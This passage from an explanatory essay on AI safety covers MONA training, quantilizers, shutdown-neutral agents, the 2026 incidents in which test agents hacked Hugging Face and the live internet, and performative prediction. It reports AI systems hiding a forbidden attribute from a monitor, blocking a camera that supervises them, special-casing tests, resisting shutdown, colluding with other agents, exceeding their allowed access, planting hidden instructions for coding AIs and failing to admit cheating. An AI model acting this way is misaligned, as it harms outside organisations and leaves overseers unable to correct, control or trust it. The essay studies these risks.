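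In another environment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training almost never triggered the monitor, but it learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described the finances of a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year as showing a very low ratio of debt to income. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that she had very little disposable income. Changing nationalities made the decisions of the model with ordinary training much less accurate but hardly affected the model trained with MONA,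 which was about as accurate as possible without knowing the nationality.

The third environment was a small grid in which a simple program earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera monitored the hole, and the game ended when it detected a box going in. With a long enough horizon, the program learned to block the camera with one box and then push in both. Trained with MONA, it pushed in only one box, as intended. The program could only move around and push boxes, so even a tiny set of actions can be enough for an agent to interfere with its own supervision.

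Because the feedback was the same, these comparisons are good evidence that the short horizon prevented the cheating. They are weaker evidence about power-seeking, because the researchers chose environments in which cheating takes several steps, and none of those environments offered power over people. A further experiment with two agents bidding in auctions was inconclusive because the agents did not settle into collusion even under ordinary training. The case for extending the result to power-seeking is theoretical. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in a simple causal model of training, ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control all later situations and rewards, while MONA gives it an incentive to control only the current ones.

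MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. An agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer into approving an action. Developers therefore have to keep each step too small to do unacceptable damage, and the researchers admit that nobody knows how small that would be for a system much more capable than people. The overseer must also base approval on judgement rather than results. When the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish each loan application and used the outcome as the approval, the model again learned to pass on the applicant's nationality covertly.

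The main drawback of MONA is that an agent trained with it will not learn good strategies that its overseer cannot recognise as good. In 2016, AlphaGo played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would probably never have found it. Such an agent could still outperform its overseer, since recognising a good plan is often easier than inventing one. But Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025, because closer monitoring seemed sufficient while the possible harm was limited.

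### Settling for less than the best

An agent might also be safer if it did not maximize its objective. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the institute, proposed an alternative she called a quantilizer.

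A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over possible actions, such as how likely an experienced human trader would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by how well they score on its objective, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its original probability. When *q* is 100%, it imitates the trader. As *q* approaches zero, it comes closer to picking the highest-scoring action the trader could conceivably take.

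Discarding the rest of the distribution makes each remaining action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. So if some actions cause hidden harm, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. The designers don't need to know how much harm each action causes, as long as the amount is never negative. Suppose one in a million of a human trader's plans would crash the market. With *q* at 1%, the quantilizer's chance of choosing such a plan is at most one in 10,000, even if all the plans that cause a crash look extremely profitable. A maximiser would choose one every time if it looked like the most profitable plan. With *q* at one in a million, the bound doesn't rule out a crash every time either.

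Small risks add up when a system acts often. If the quantilizer in this example chose 10,000 plans and met the bound exactly, the chance of at least one crash would be about 63%, compared with 1% for the human trader. The bound also weakens quickly if the system quantilizes each step of a plan separately. If it kept the better half of the options at each of 20 steps, a disastrous sequence could become about a million times as likely as under the trusted distribution.

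The same arithmetic limits how often a quantilizer produces unusually good plans. A brilliant plan that a human trader would produce once in a billion attempts turns up at most once in ten million when *q* is 1%. *Explained Simply*, an introduction to the idea, accepts this loss of capability in exchange for safety and says quantilizers are only theoretical so far. Farquhar and colleagues object that it is hard to choose *q* or find the right distribution. Finding the distribution seems the worse problem. Human behaviour is a sensible starting point for buying shares, but nobody has a record of how trustworthy people behave with a superhuman system's abilities.

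A simpler idea is the satisficer, which accepts any option that is good enough. A trading system that only has to earn $10,000 could still choose a plan that earns a billion dollars by crashing the market, because that plan also meets the target and the rule gives no reason to prefer a modest trade. Its choice may depend on which acceptable plan it finds first. If the target is a 99.9% chance of earning $10,000, gaining extra power might even be the easiest way to reach it. A quantilizer is safer because basing its choices on what people ordinarily do makes it cautious, whereas a satisficer is constrained only by its threshold.

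### Indifference to how long the agent runs

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes making an agent indifferent to when somebody switches it off, while leaving its goals and abilities largely unchanged. Thornley intends this as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to make an agent do what people want and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. Those two aims depend on complicated human preferences. For example, it is fine for an agent to avoid shutdown by pleasing its user, but not by manipulating them. Thornley's proposal depends instead on how long an agent runs, which is much easier to observe.

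Suppose an agent wants to make as many paperclips as possible and may run for a short or a long time. If it just works, the two lengths are equally likely, and it makes 10 paperclips in a short run and 100 in a long one. If it spends some effort interfering with its off switch, the chance of a short run falls to 10%, but it makes only 9 paperclips in a short run and 99 in a long one. Working gives an average of 55 paperclips and interfering gives 90, so an ordinary maximiser interferes. Thornley's agent ignores the probabilities of the two lengths and compares the sums, which are 10 + 100 = 110 for working and 9 + 99 = 108 for interfering. It therefore leaves the switch alone, even though it has the same misguided goal.

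He calls this condition Neutrality+. In general, if options *X* and *Y* could each lead to the same finite set of lengths, the agent chooses *X* over *Y* whenever

Σ *u*(*X* | *l*) > Σ *u*(*Y* | *l*),

where *u*(*X* | *l*) is the expected utility of *X* if the run has length *l*, and the sums cover every possible length. Thornley derives this from a simpler condition, together with some others, which he abbreviates as POST. An agent that satisfies POST has preferences only between runs of the same length. Here a preference simply means that the agent always makes the same choice, so an agent without one chooses at random.

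For POST, Thornley wants the agent to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, however much either is improved. Valuing them equally would not be enough, because one extra paperclip in the longer run would then make the agent prefer that run and give it a reason to resist shutdown. Thornley compares the lack of preference he wants to choosing between pistachio and mint ice cream. Someone might choose between them at random, and still do so when the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they always prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint. Similarly, no number of extra paperclips would make the agent prefer one length to another.

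Training can encourage this by paying less for repeating oneself. The agent plays the same short game many times and cannot remember earlier rounds. In round *i*, the usual reward for its performance is multiplied by

λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*),

where *a* counts how often it has already chosen a run of this length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. With two lengths and λ at 0.9, an agent that chose a long run in the first two rounds would get 0.9 of the usual reward for choosing another in the third, and 1.11 times the usual reward for choosing a short one. Because it can't remember what it did before, its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then do as well as it can within that length.

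The experiments so far are small. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), Thornley and colleagues used simple agents that learned to collect coins on a grid. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids, each with a button that delays shutdown, and tested them on 200 others. On any given grid, conventionally trained agents almost always chose the same length of time before shutdown. Agents trained with the new reward varied their choice, scoring about 0.75 on a measure where an even split scores 1. They also collected 74% of the coin value available in the time they chose, compared with 64% to 67% for the conventional agents. The researchers had not expected this improvement, and suspect that some randomness stopped the agents from learning the training grids too closely.

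A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports a more relevant test with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. After training them to choose between runs of fixed lengths, the researchers gave them a new option, which made a longer run more likely but lowered the score at every length. The average probability of choosing this option fell from 62% before training to 30% afterwards for Qwen, and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of prompts on which it was the most likely choice fell from more than half to less than 1% for both models. In an earlier experiment, the rate at which a smaller Llama model chose to influence a human overseer fell from 91% to 47%.

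These are large improvements, but in theory a neutral agent should never take such an option. A system that interfered with its off switch 30% of the time would soon do so if it had several chances. Developers could almost eliminate the interference in the later test by making the models always pick their most likely answer, but this would also eliminate the random choice between lengths on which the theory relies. Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at every length. This mistake may be safe, but it suggests that the model learned something cruder than neutrality.

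Thorstad objects that indifference to length makes agents much less useful. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An agent that satisfies POST would choose the longer game only about half the time, however many extra coins it contained. He compares the agent to somebody who refuses to pay tax because they would be better off with the money whether or not they end up in jail. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from total coins collected. Thornley replies that agents in the real world rarely choose a length outright. They choose between uncertain options, and Neutrality+ makes them act like maximisers that are certain they cannot affect when shutdown happens. Such an agent could do most jobs well, but it would be poorly suited to a job that consists largely of keeping itself running. Cullen and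 colleagues have not yet tested this reply experimentally.

The condition's gaps matter more for catastrophic risk. A neutral agent has no reason to leave the off switch alone if it can interfere without giving anything up, and Qwen was close to indifferent in a control test of this kind. The agent would also have a reason to take over other people's computers if doing so would produce more paperclips however long it ran. Thornley's proposal is meant to preserve people's ability to switch such an agent off, which helps only if they notice the problem in time. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to test agents on more realistic work. It inserts a shutdown request partway through a recorded task and lets the agent stop, postpone, refuse, or first check that the request comes from a trusted operator.

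### Would the limits last?

A limited agent might build an unlimited one. In a comment on *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a defender of Thornley's proposal concedes that POST doesn't rule this out, because an agent would create others if that seemed useful for every possible length of run. But the easiest way for an agent to make another is to copy itself, and the copy would be neutral too. Making an agent that wasn't neutral would probably require a new training process. People could watch for that, and the new agent might not share the first one's goals. A neutral agent also wouldn't sacrifice anything to avoid shutdown by hiding what it was doing.

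This reply is only partly convincing. Companies already sell access to capable agents, so an agent with money and an internet connection could hire one without training anything. It might also hide its helper for a different reason, if people who found the helper would delete it and leave the original agent running. The other limits vary in how well they discourage an agent from building a successor. MONA gives an agent no incentive to build one unless the overseer approves. A quantilizer is unlikely to build one if its trusted distribution comes from stockbrokers, but much more likely to if it comes from AI engineers. A satisficer could treat building a maximiser as an acceptable way to reach its target.

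Another worry is that agents might lose their limits, either through further training or because they see a reason to change. Agents with incomplete preferences are vulnerable to what philosophers call a money pump, a series of trades that leaves them worse off. For example, someone who prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but has no preference between either and pistachio, might swap the mint with chocolate chips for pistachio and then the pistachio for plain mint. An agent that foresaw this might decide to acquire the missing preferences. Thornley answers that it could instead make a plan, such as never accepting anything worse than what it has given up, and stick to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, but Thornley only needs it to be possible.

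That answer shows that an agent need not abandon neutrality, but ordinary training might still remove it. Thornley explains that in the standard setting, where an agent can always tell what situation it is in, at least one best strategy involves no randomness. Further training of that kind could therefore teach a neutral agent to prefer longer runs again. Similarly, MONA removes one incentive for long-term plans, but a model may already have learned to plan in earlier training, much as models that learn to predict one word at a time can write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues warn that if developers give a model a stable character, it may pursue schemes that MONA never rewarded.

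Finally, unlimited agents might outcompete limited ones. How serious this is depends on the limit. Confining a general agent to a few harmless actions removes most of its value, while Thornley's method seems to take little training, at least on small grids. On the programming task, MONA produced better code than ordinary training, but this showed only on the thorough tests that the researchers had kept separate. The ordinarily trained model, which cheated, earned more of the reward used in training, so a company that compared the two by that reward would have chosen it.

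## What did AI agents with narrow tasks do in 2026?

A capable agent with a modest goal may still do harm, because information and access help with small goals as well as large ones. An agent that only has to pass a test doesn't need control over the world, but it may benefit from using other people's computers. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of agents with narrow tasks attacked real organisations. Their behaviour is better evidence on this point than the examples from boat races and mazes.

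### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent received software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves the break-in worked. Under the instructions, other methods would not count. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and intended each to work alone, without internet access.

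Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that about 1,200 of the agents found one another on an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

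OpenAI's technical report says that during the attack, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in the following week, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

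Wijk and colleagues found that the agents turned to Hugging Face hoping to find clues about how the test's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. Many of the tasks were impossible, because the specified flaw could not be used to reach the flag. The test's developers had not intended this, but it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag, so they set out to learn how it worked.

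The investigators had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. About 60 seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding the scorer, and about 30 by finding solutions or records. The investigators did not check these labels in detail and often found the two motives hard to separate.

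OpenAI's scorer did not run the check that the agents expected, so they could have submitted their flags on the first day and received full marks.

A narrow task limits an agent's efforts only if the agent can finish it or is willing to give up. A robot sent to fetch coffee stops when it has the coffee. But if the shop is closed and the robot never gives up, the errand no longer limits what it might try next. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and that they were more likely to use the message board when their task was harder and when they could work on it for longer.

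The goal did seem to limit what the agents sought from Hugging Face. One of the main coordinators on the board hoped the company's servers might be connected to its own test, and appeared to lose interest when other agents found no connection. Wijk and colleagues attribute the later fall in activity partly to a lack of useful information about the scorer. But many agents had also stopped running by then, probably because some outside process ended them.

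### What the agents knew

Like the language model that refused Thorstad's plan for curing cancer, the July agents often showed they understood what people would object to. In their chains of thought (the text a model produces as it works through a problem), many noted that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Their behavior is a real example of Carlsmith's point that knowing what people want differs from pursuing it.

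Such doubts sometimes changed what agents did. One agent asked the board for consent to email a researcher and request access to a dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. OpenAI describes a few others that saw the attack on the board and declined to take part. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely limited what agents did, and that no agent tried to alert a human.

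The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of all the agents, but most of the others never found the message board. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% joined in. The low overall share therefore mainly reflects how few agents had the opportunity to join, and is a poor guide to how many would have refused.

The agents also strayed from their assigned goals in ways one would not expect from the usual argument about instrumental convergence. Many shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks. Some that were running out of time agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own results, so that other agents could learn from the outcome. In one case a coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Some of these volunteers thought their own tasks were already hopeless, so they may have felt they had little to lose,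 but an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to volunteer.

OpenAI lists agents adopting other agents' goals as one of four patterns that contributed to the incident. It thinks the unauthorised communication came from training in which models learned to work in teams. A developer who relies on an agent's modest goal for safety therefore also has to ensure that the agent keeps that goal when it interacts with other agents.

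The evidence for all of this has major limitations. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say this left out nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

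### Other tests, with fewer surprises in the setup

The UK government's AI Security Institute had similar trouble between 25 and 28 July, when agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network, but according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, some contacted real people with malicious files or planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems.

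The institute's technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, says the attempts failed and caused no known harm, but that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. These runs are therefore weaker evidence of disregard for people than the Hugging Face attack, where many agents explicitly noted that they were attacking an outside company. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

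In the other 112 runs, the institute found no such action. Less serious rule-breaking seems to be more common. In earlier cybersecurity tests, the institute counted an agent as cheating if it took an out-of-scope or prohibited action to complete its task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model tried this at least sometimes, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Models often failed to admit it when questioned afterwards.

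Later results for a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, are mixed. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's system card, the safety document published with the model, describes independent tests in which Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks on people who maintain open-source software. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims by tampering with something they rely on, such as shared software. Astra also created fake identities, and sometimes asked for permission but went ahead without getting it.

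Yet OpenAI reports that Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned or destructive actions in realistic browsing and office work. Both findings could be right, because a model might behave better than its predecessor in office work and still take dangerous actions when given a hacking task.

### Did training or testing cause this?

In a September 2026 post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio attributes the behaviour to how developers train these models. A model first learns to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and picks up patterns that reflect those goals. Developers then reward it for correct answers, completed tasks and responses that people approve of. After training, the model still behaves as if it were pursuing whatever earned reward, even though nobody specified that goal. Bengio explains signs of self-preservation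 by instrumental convergence, and adds that agents with overlapping goals benefit from working together.

Bengio says that "seek" and "try" are shorthand for a mechanism, and that his argument does not require the systems to be conscious. Training a larger model for longer makes it better at finding actions that achieve its goals. He therefore thinks such behaviour could become more severe as models improve, unless developers change their training principles.

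OpenAI's records support the reward part of this explanation. During training, one agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. In one of the training runs behind the internal model, OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings beyond the permitted limits more often as training went on. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication also increased. The imitation part is harder to check. The agents' talk of collectives and sacrifice sounds like something from human writing, but training in teamwork could have produced much of the same behaviour.

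The rival explanation is that developers and testers gave agents too much access and set the tests up badly. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it gives its customers, and it was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. In a later experiment, OpenAI used the instructions and scaffold of its public products, and the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

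People also missed chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that the company failed to act on several signs of trouble. An internal team had noticed message-board activity in late May. On 27 June, responders linked a security alert to agents using a message board but advised that the test need not stop. The UK institute had deliberately given its agents internet access without telling them how they could use it. According to OpenAI, the institute names this as a potential contributing cause.

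The agents could reach real organisations because they had too much access, but that doesn't explain why they attacked those organisations. Five of the seven models in the UK runs took no unsanctioned action. Unless Mythos 5 accounted for most of the runs or had much freer access, the difference in behaviour is probably due partly to the models' skill or inclinations.

Both explanations could be true, since training could produce the inclination and a careless test could let the agent act on it. But they lead to different forecasts. Better isolation and monitoring should prevent most repeats if the setup was mostly to blame, but if training was, the inclination will remain in agents deployed with real access. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users'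 intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. That makes it harder to treat the July incident as a one-off, though nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many runs produced the 44 incidents.

### From incidents to loss of control

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers did not intend). They assessed whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory.

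They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the evidence rather than a probability. It means that some evidence points towards the risk but has serious weaknesses. They gave most of the properties the same grade. The evidence on whether AI systems can replicate themselves was conflicting, and the evidence on whether they understand their own situation leaned slightly against it. No study did well on whether its results would hold in the real world.

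The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the incidents of 2026. The Hugging Face attack provides some of the missing real-world evidence, mainly about reward hacking, because the targets were real and nobody had designed the situation to tempt the agents. It also provides evidence about deception. At least a fifth of the agents that the investigators studied showed clear interest in tampering with their own records, though in the cases found the intended target was the automated scorer rather than people. Some agents volunteered to end their own runs, which is evidence against a general drive for self-preservation.

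An incident like this is also far from a catastrophe. Uuk and colleagues grade loss of control by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop. The lowest grade, deviation, is neither severe nor persistent. Bounded loss of control is severe but can be interrupted, and strict loss of control, the next grade up, is severe and hard to interrupt. The July attack caused real damage, but it belongs in one of the lower two grades because Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July and OpenAI began stopping the test runs about a week later.

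In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how close different models come to the conditions for loss of control. They scored 13 models on misaligned motives, the capability to do harm and the ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores, so a very low score on any one makes the overall score low. The overall scores correlated strongly (0.84) with how often the models completed harmful objectives undetected in 400 simulated cases. This correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers built the cases from the same three factors. More usefully, they found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities but failed at different rates, which they attribute to a difference in evading monitoring.

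The incidents show that a narrow task does not always keep a capable agent within acceptable means. The agents in July had a very modest goal, and they broke into another company to pursue it. But not every capable agent with a flawed goal will do something similar, since most runs in the UK tests contained no unsanctioned action. None of the agents in either case had the restrictions on planning or preferences that researchers have proposed to make agents safer, so neither result is evidence for or against those designs.

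These results are hard to extend to more capable agents. Hacking tests are unusual because they ask agents to break into software and often remove the safeguards that would discourage them, so ordinary work might produce far fewer attacks. But the harm was limited partly because the agents duplicated work, got in one another's way and misunderstood how OpenAI was grading them. Better agents would make fewer of these mistakes.

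More capable agents could have avoided the attack without being any more trustworthy. An agent that understood the scorer correctly would have submitted its flag on the first day, left Hugging Face alone and received full marks by cheating. A fall in dramatic incidents therefore might not mean that agents had become safer. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last one. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping. A good test of that training would give agents more impossible tasks, with a way to cheat that they have reason to think nobody will notice.

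## How can a system that only predicts cause harm?

The agents attacked Hugging Face by running code on its servers. A predictor only outputs an estimate, so it can cause harm only through the people or machines that use its estimate. The simplest case is a confident but wrong estimate.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) recounts a medical example from 2015. A model predicted a lower risk of pneumonia for patients with asthma than for other patients. The pattern was real, but it existed because doctors were already treating asthmatic patients more aggressively. If a hospital had treated them less aggressively because of the prediction, it would have removed the cause of the low risk. The model could be dangerous without having a goal, and more records of the same kind would only have increased its confidence in the prediction.

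An experienced doctor might well catch a model's mistake in allocating beds at one hospital, but the mistake would be harder to catch if hundreds of hospitals let the same model allocate beds automatically. An early-warning system that reported a missile attack with 99% confidence when there was none could do far more damage, especially if the report triggered a response before anyone could check it. The size of the harm depends on what people have connected the forecast to and how quickly they can notice an error, and depends little on whether the forecaster is an agent.

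### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also alter the outcome it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such forecasts performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). If a bank's model estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast can also make the predicted outcome less likely. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that prompts drastic public health measures and then looks mistaken because they worked. Performative effects are common, but *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) goes a little too far in saying that they occur whenever a prediction concerns people, since a forecast that nobody sees or uses changes nothing.

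Let *p* be the published probability of some event, and *f*(*p*) the probability that the event has once people have read the forecast. The expected squared error of the forecast is

*f*(*p*) × (1 − *f*(*p*)) + (*p* − *f*(*p*))².

The first part measures how uncertain the outcome is. It is largest when the event is a toss-up and shrinks to zero as the event becomes certain or impossible. The second part measures how far the forecast is from the true probability. An ordinary forecaster can reduce only the second part, but a performative forecast can also reduce the first by making the outcome more predictable.

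A published forecast is stable if no other forecast would have fitted the outcomes that followed better. Here that means *p* = *f*(*p*), so a stable forecast is also calibrated, meaning that events with a forecast of 20% happen 20% of the time. A forecast is optimal if it has the lowest expected error when each candidate is judged by the outcomes it would have produced. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains that stability is judged in hindsight, while optimality depends on what would have happened under other forecasts.

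A forecast that proves correct once published doesn't always have the lowest expected error. In one version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's chance of landing heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable, because publishing it makes the chance of heads exactly 75%. But a forecast of 83% has a slightly lower expected squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188), although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. Exaggerating moves the forecast away from the true probability, but it reduces the error overall because it also makes the coin more predictable.

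Several forecasts can also be stable at once, with very different consequences. Suppose a newspaper publishes an estimate of the chance that savers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. If the estimate is under 30%, savers mostly stay calm and the true chance of a run is 5%. If it is 30% or above, they panic and the true chance is 99%. Forecasts of 5% and 99% are therefore both calibrated, and their only remaining error comes from the uncertainty of the outcome.

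| Published forecast | True chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 |

The forecast that causes the bank run has about a fifth of the error of the one that prevents it, so anyone who chose forecasters by how accurate they turned out to be would choose the one whose forecast ruins the bank.

This measure favours the forecast that leads to the more predictable outcome, whether or not the bank survives. If a reassuring forecast calmed savers enough to leave only a 0.5% chance of a run, its expected error would be about 0.005 and it would win. The measure therefore protects the bank only when survival is the more predictable outcome.

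The researcher Abram Demski wrote a short story about a machine called Predict-O-Matic, whose makers want only accurate forecasts. The machine ends up interfering with the world in ways they never intended. For example, if it forecasts that stocks will rise, the forecast itself makes them rise. But training a real system for accuracy would not obviously lead it to make forecasts that come true because of their own effects.

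### When does training reward the effect?

A selection process favors the 99% forecast only if it compares forecasts after they have affected outcomes. Training on a fixed set of past records never does this, because no prediction can change outcomes that are already recorded.

Retraining on new data doesn't necessarily correct a harmful forecast either. Suppose the newspaper starts with a forecast of 10%, and regularly replaces its forecast with the frequency of runs that followed the last one. Runs happen 5% of the time, so the next forecast is 5%, and it stays there. If the newspaper starts at 40%, perhaps because its records come from a banking crisis, runs happen 99% of the time and the forecast settles at 99%. Retraining doesn't move the forecast from either value to the other, so an unlucky start is enough to keep it at 99%. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) even describes a case in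 which retraining settles on the worst model available, judged by the outcomes each model produces.

Krueger and colleagues looked for training methods that reward a program for changing its own data. In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best guess for both was zero. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them stopped the other from varying at the next step, which made it perfectly predictable. With ordinary training, the program almost always made the best guess for both numbers. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the program often made a bad guess about one number to make the other predictable. Each copy was still trained only to improve its current guess, but the selection step rewarded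 this trick, largely because it compared copies after their earlier guesses had taken effect.

A second test used a game in which cooperating lost the program half a point immediately and earned it one point at the next step. The researchers set the discount factor γ to 0, so the program should have ignored the later point and never cooperated. Population-based training again made it cooperate. More surprisingly, a simple learning method called Q-learning also led to cooperation, without any selection between copies. In three of five runs, the program cooperated 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last action, it mostly cooperated just after cooperating, when rewards were higher. It then wrongly attributed the higher rewards to its current choice. Setting γ to 0, as some proposals for short-sighted agents do, therefore does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

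The researchers also simulated a news service. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers with little interest in the top article became less likely to return. Recommenders that went through population-based training became accurate sooner, but they also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. In a typical run, only one type of reader was left after a few hundred steps. When compared at equal accuracy, these recommenders caused more change than ordinary ones only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that a predictor has to be fairly good before it can exploit its influence.

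Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by moving each program to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that any change it made would benefit another program instead. This largely worked in the two simple tests but failed in the news simulation.

The programs were tiny, and the researchers built each environment so that predictions would shift the data. The results demonstrate a mechanism but don't show how often it operates in commercial systems. Still, the conditions for it are ordinary. A company that tries several recommenders on real users and keeps the one that performs best is selecting by results in much the same way, even if it trained each one on fixed data.

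### Can a better score fix this?

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) considered a forecaster that knows how its forecasts affect the world and tries to get the best score. Proper scoring rules, such as squared error, give an honest forecast the best expected score as long as the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that no strictly proper rule guarantees this when forecasts are performative, meaning that they can affect the outcome. Even when only one calibrated forecast exists, another forecast may score better.

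In one version of the bank run example, savers respond gradually to the forecast instead of panicking at a threshold. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all calibrated, because each leads to a run with the probability it states. But the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 100%, which produces a run about 95% of the time.

For questions with two possible answers, designers can choose a scoring rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to calibrated as they like, provided they know a limit on how strongly forecasts influence outcomes. But under such a rule, the same error is penalized far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained with it might predict well near two-thirds and badly near one-half. When several forecasts are calibrated, the highest or lowest of them still scores best. With three or more possible answers, no proper scoring rule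 can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to calibrated. In 948 simulated cases with five possible answers, the straight-line distance between the forecast with the best quadratic score and the true probabilities averaged 0.1.

Changing what the training compares works better. If each update treats the outcome as given and only moves the forecast towards it, the forecaster gains nothing from choosing a forecast for its effect on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, several such methods produce calibrated or nearly calibrated forecasts. The "Scientist AI" that Bengio and colleagues propose relies on a related idea. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead has predictors compete in a zero-sum game, so no predictor should gain an advantage by making an event easier for everyone to predict.

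A calibrated forecast can still cause a bank run. If savers read that a run is 99% likely and withdraw their money, their withdrawals make the forecast accurate. Which calibrated forecast the system learns to give may depend on where its training started. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that an honest forecaster could settle on a bad outcome, and they would ideally prefer a forecaster that doesn't consider its own influence at all.

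### An oracle with no readers

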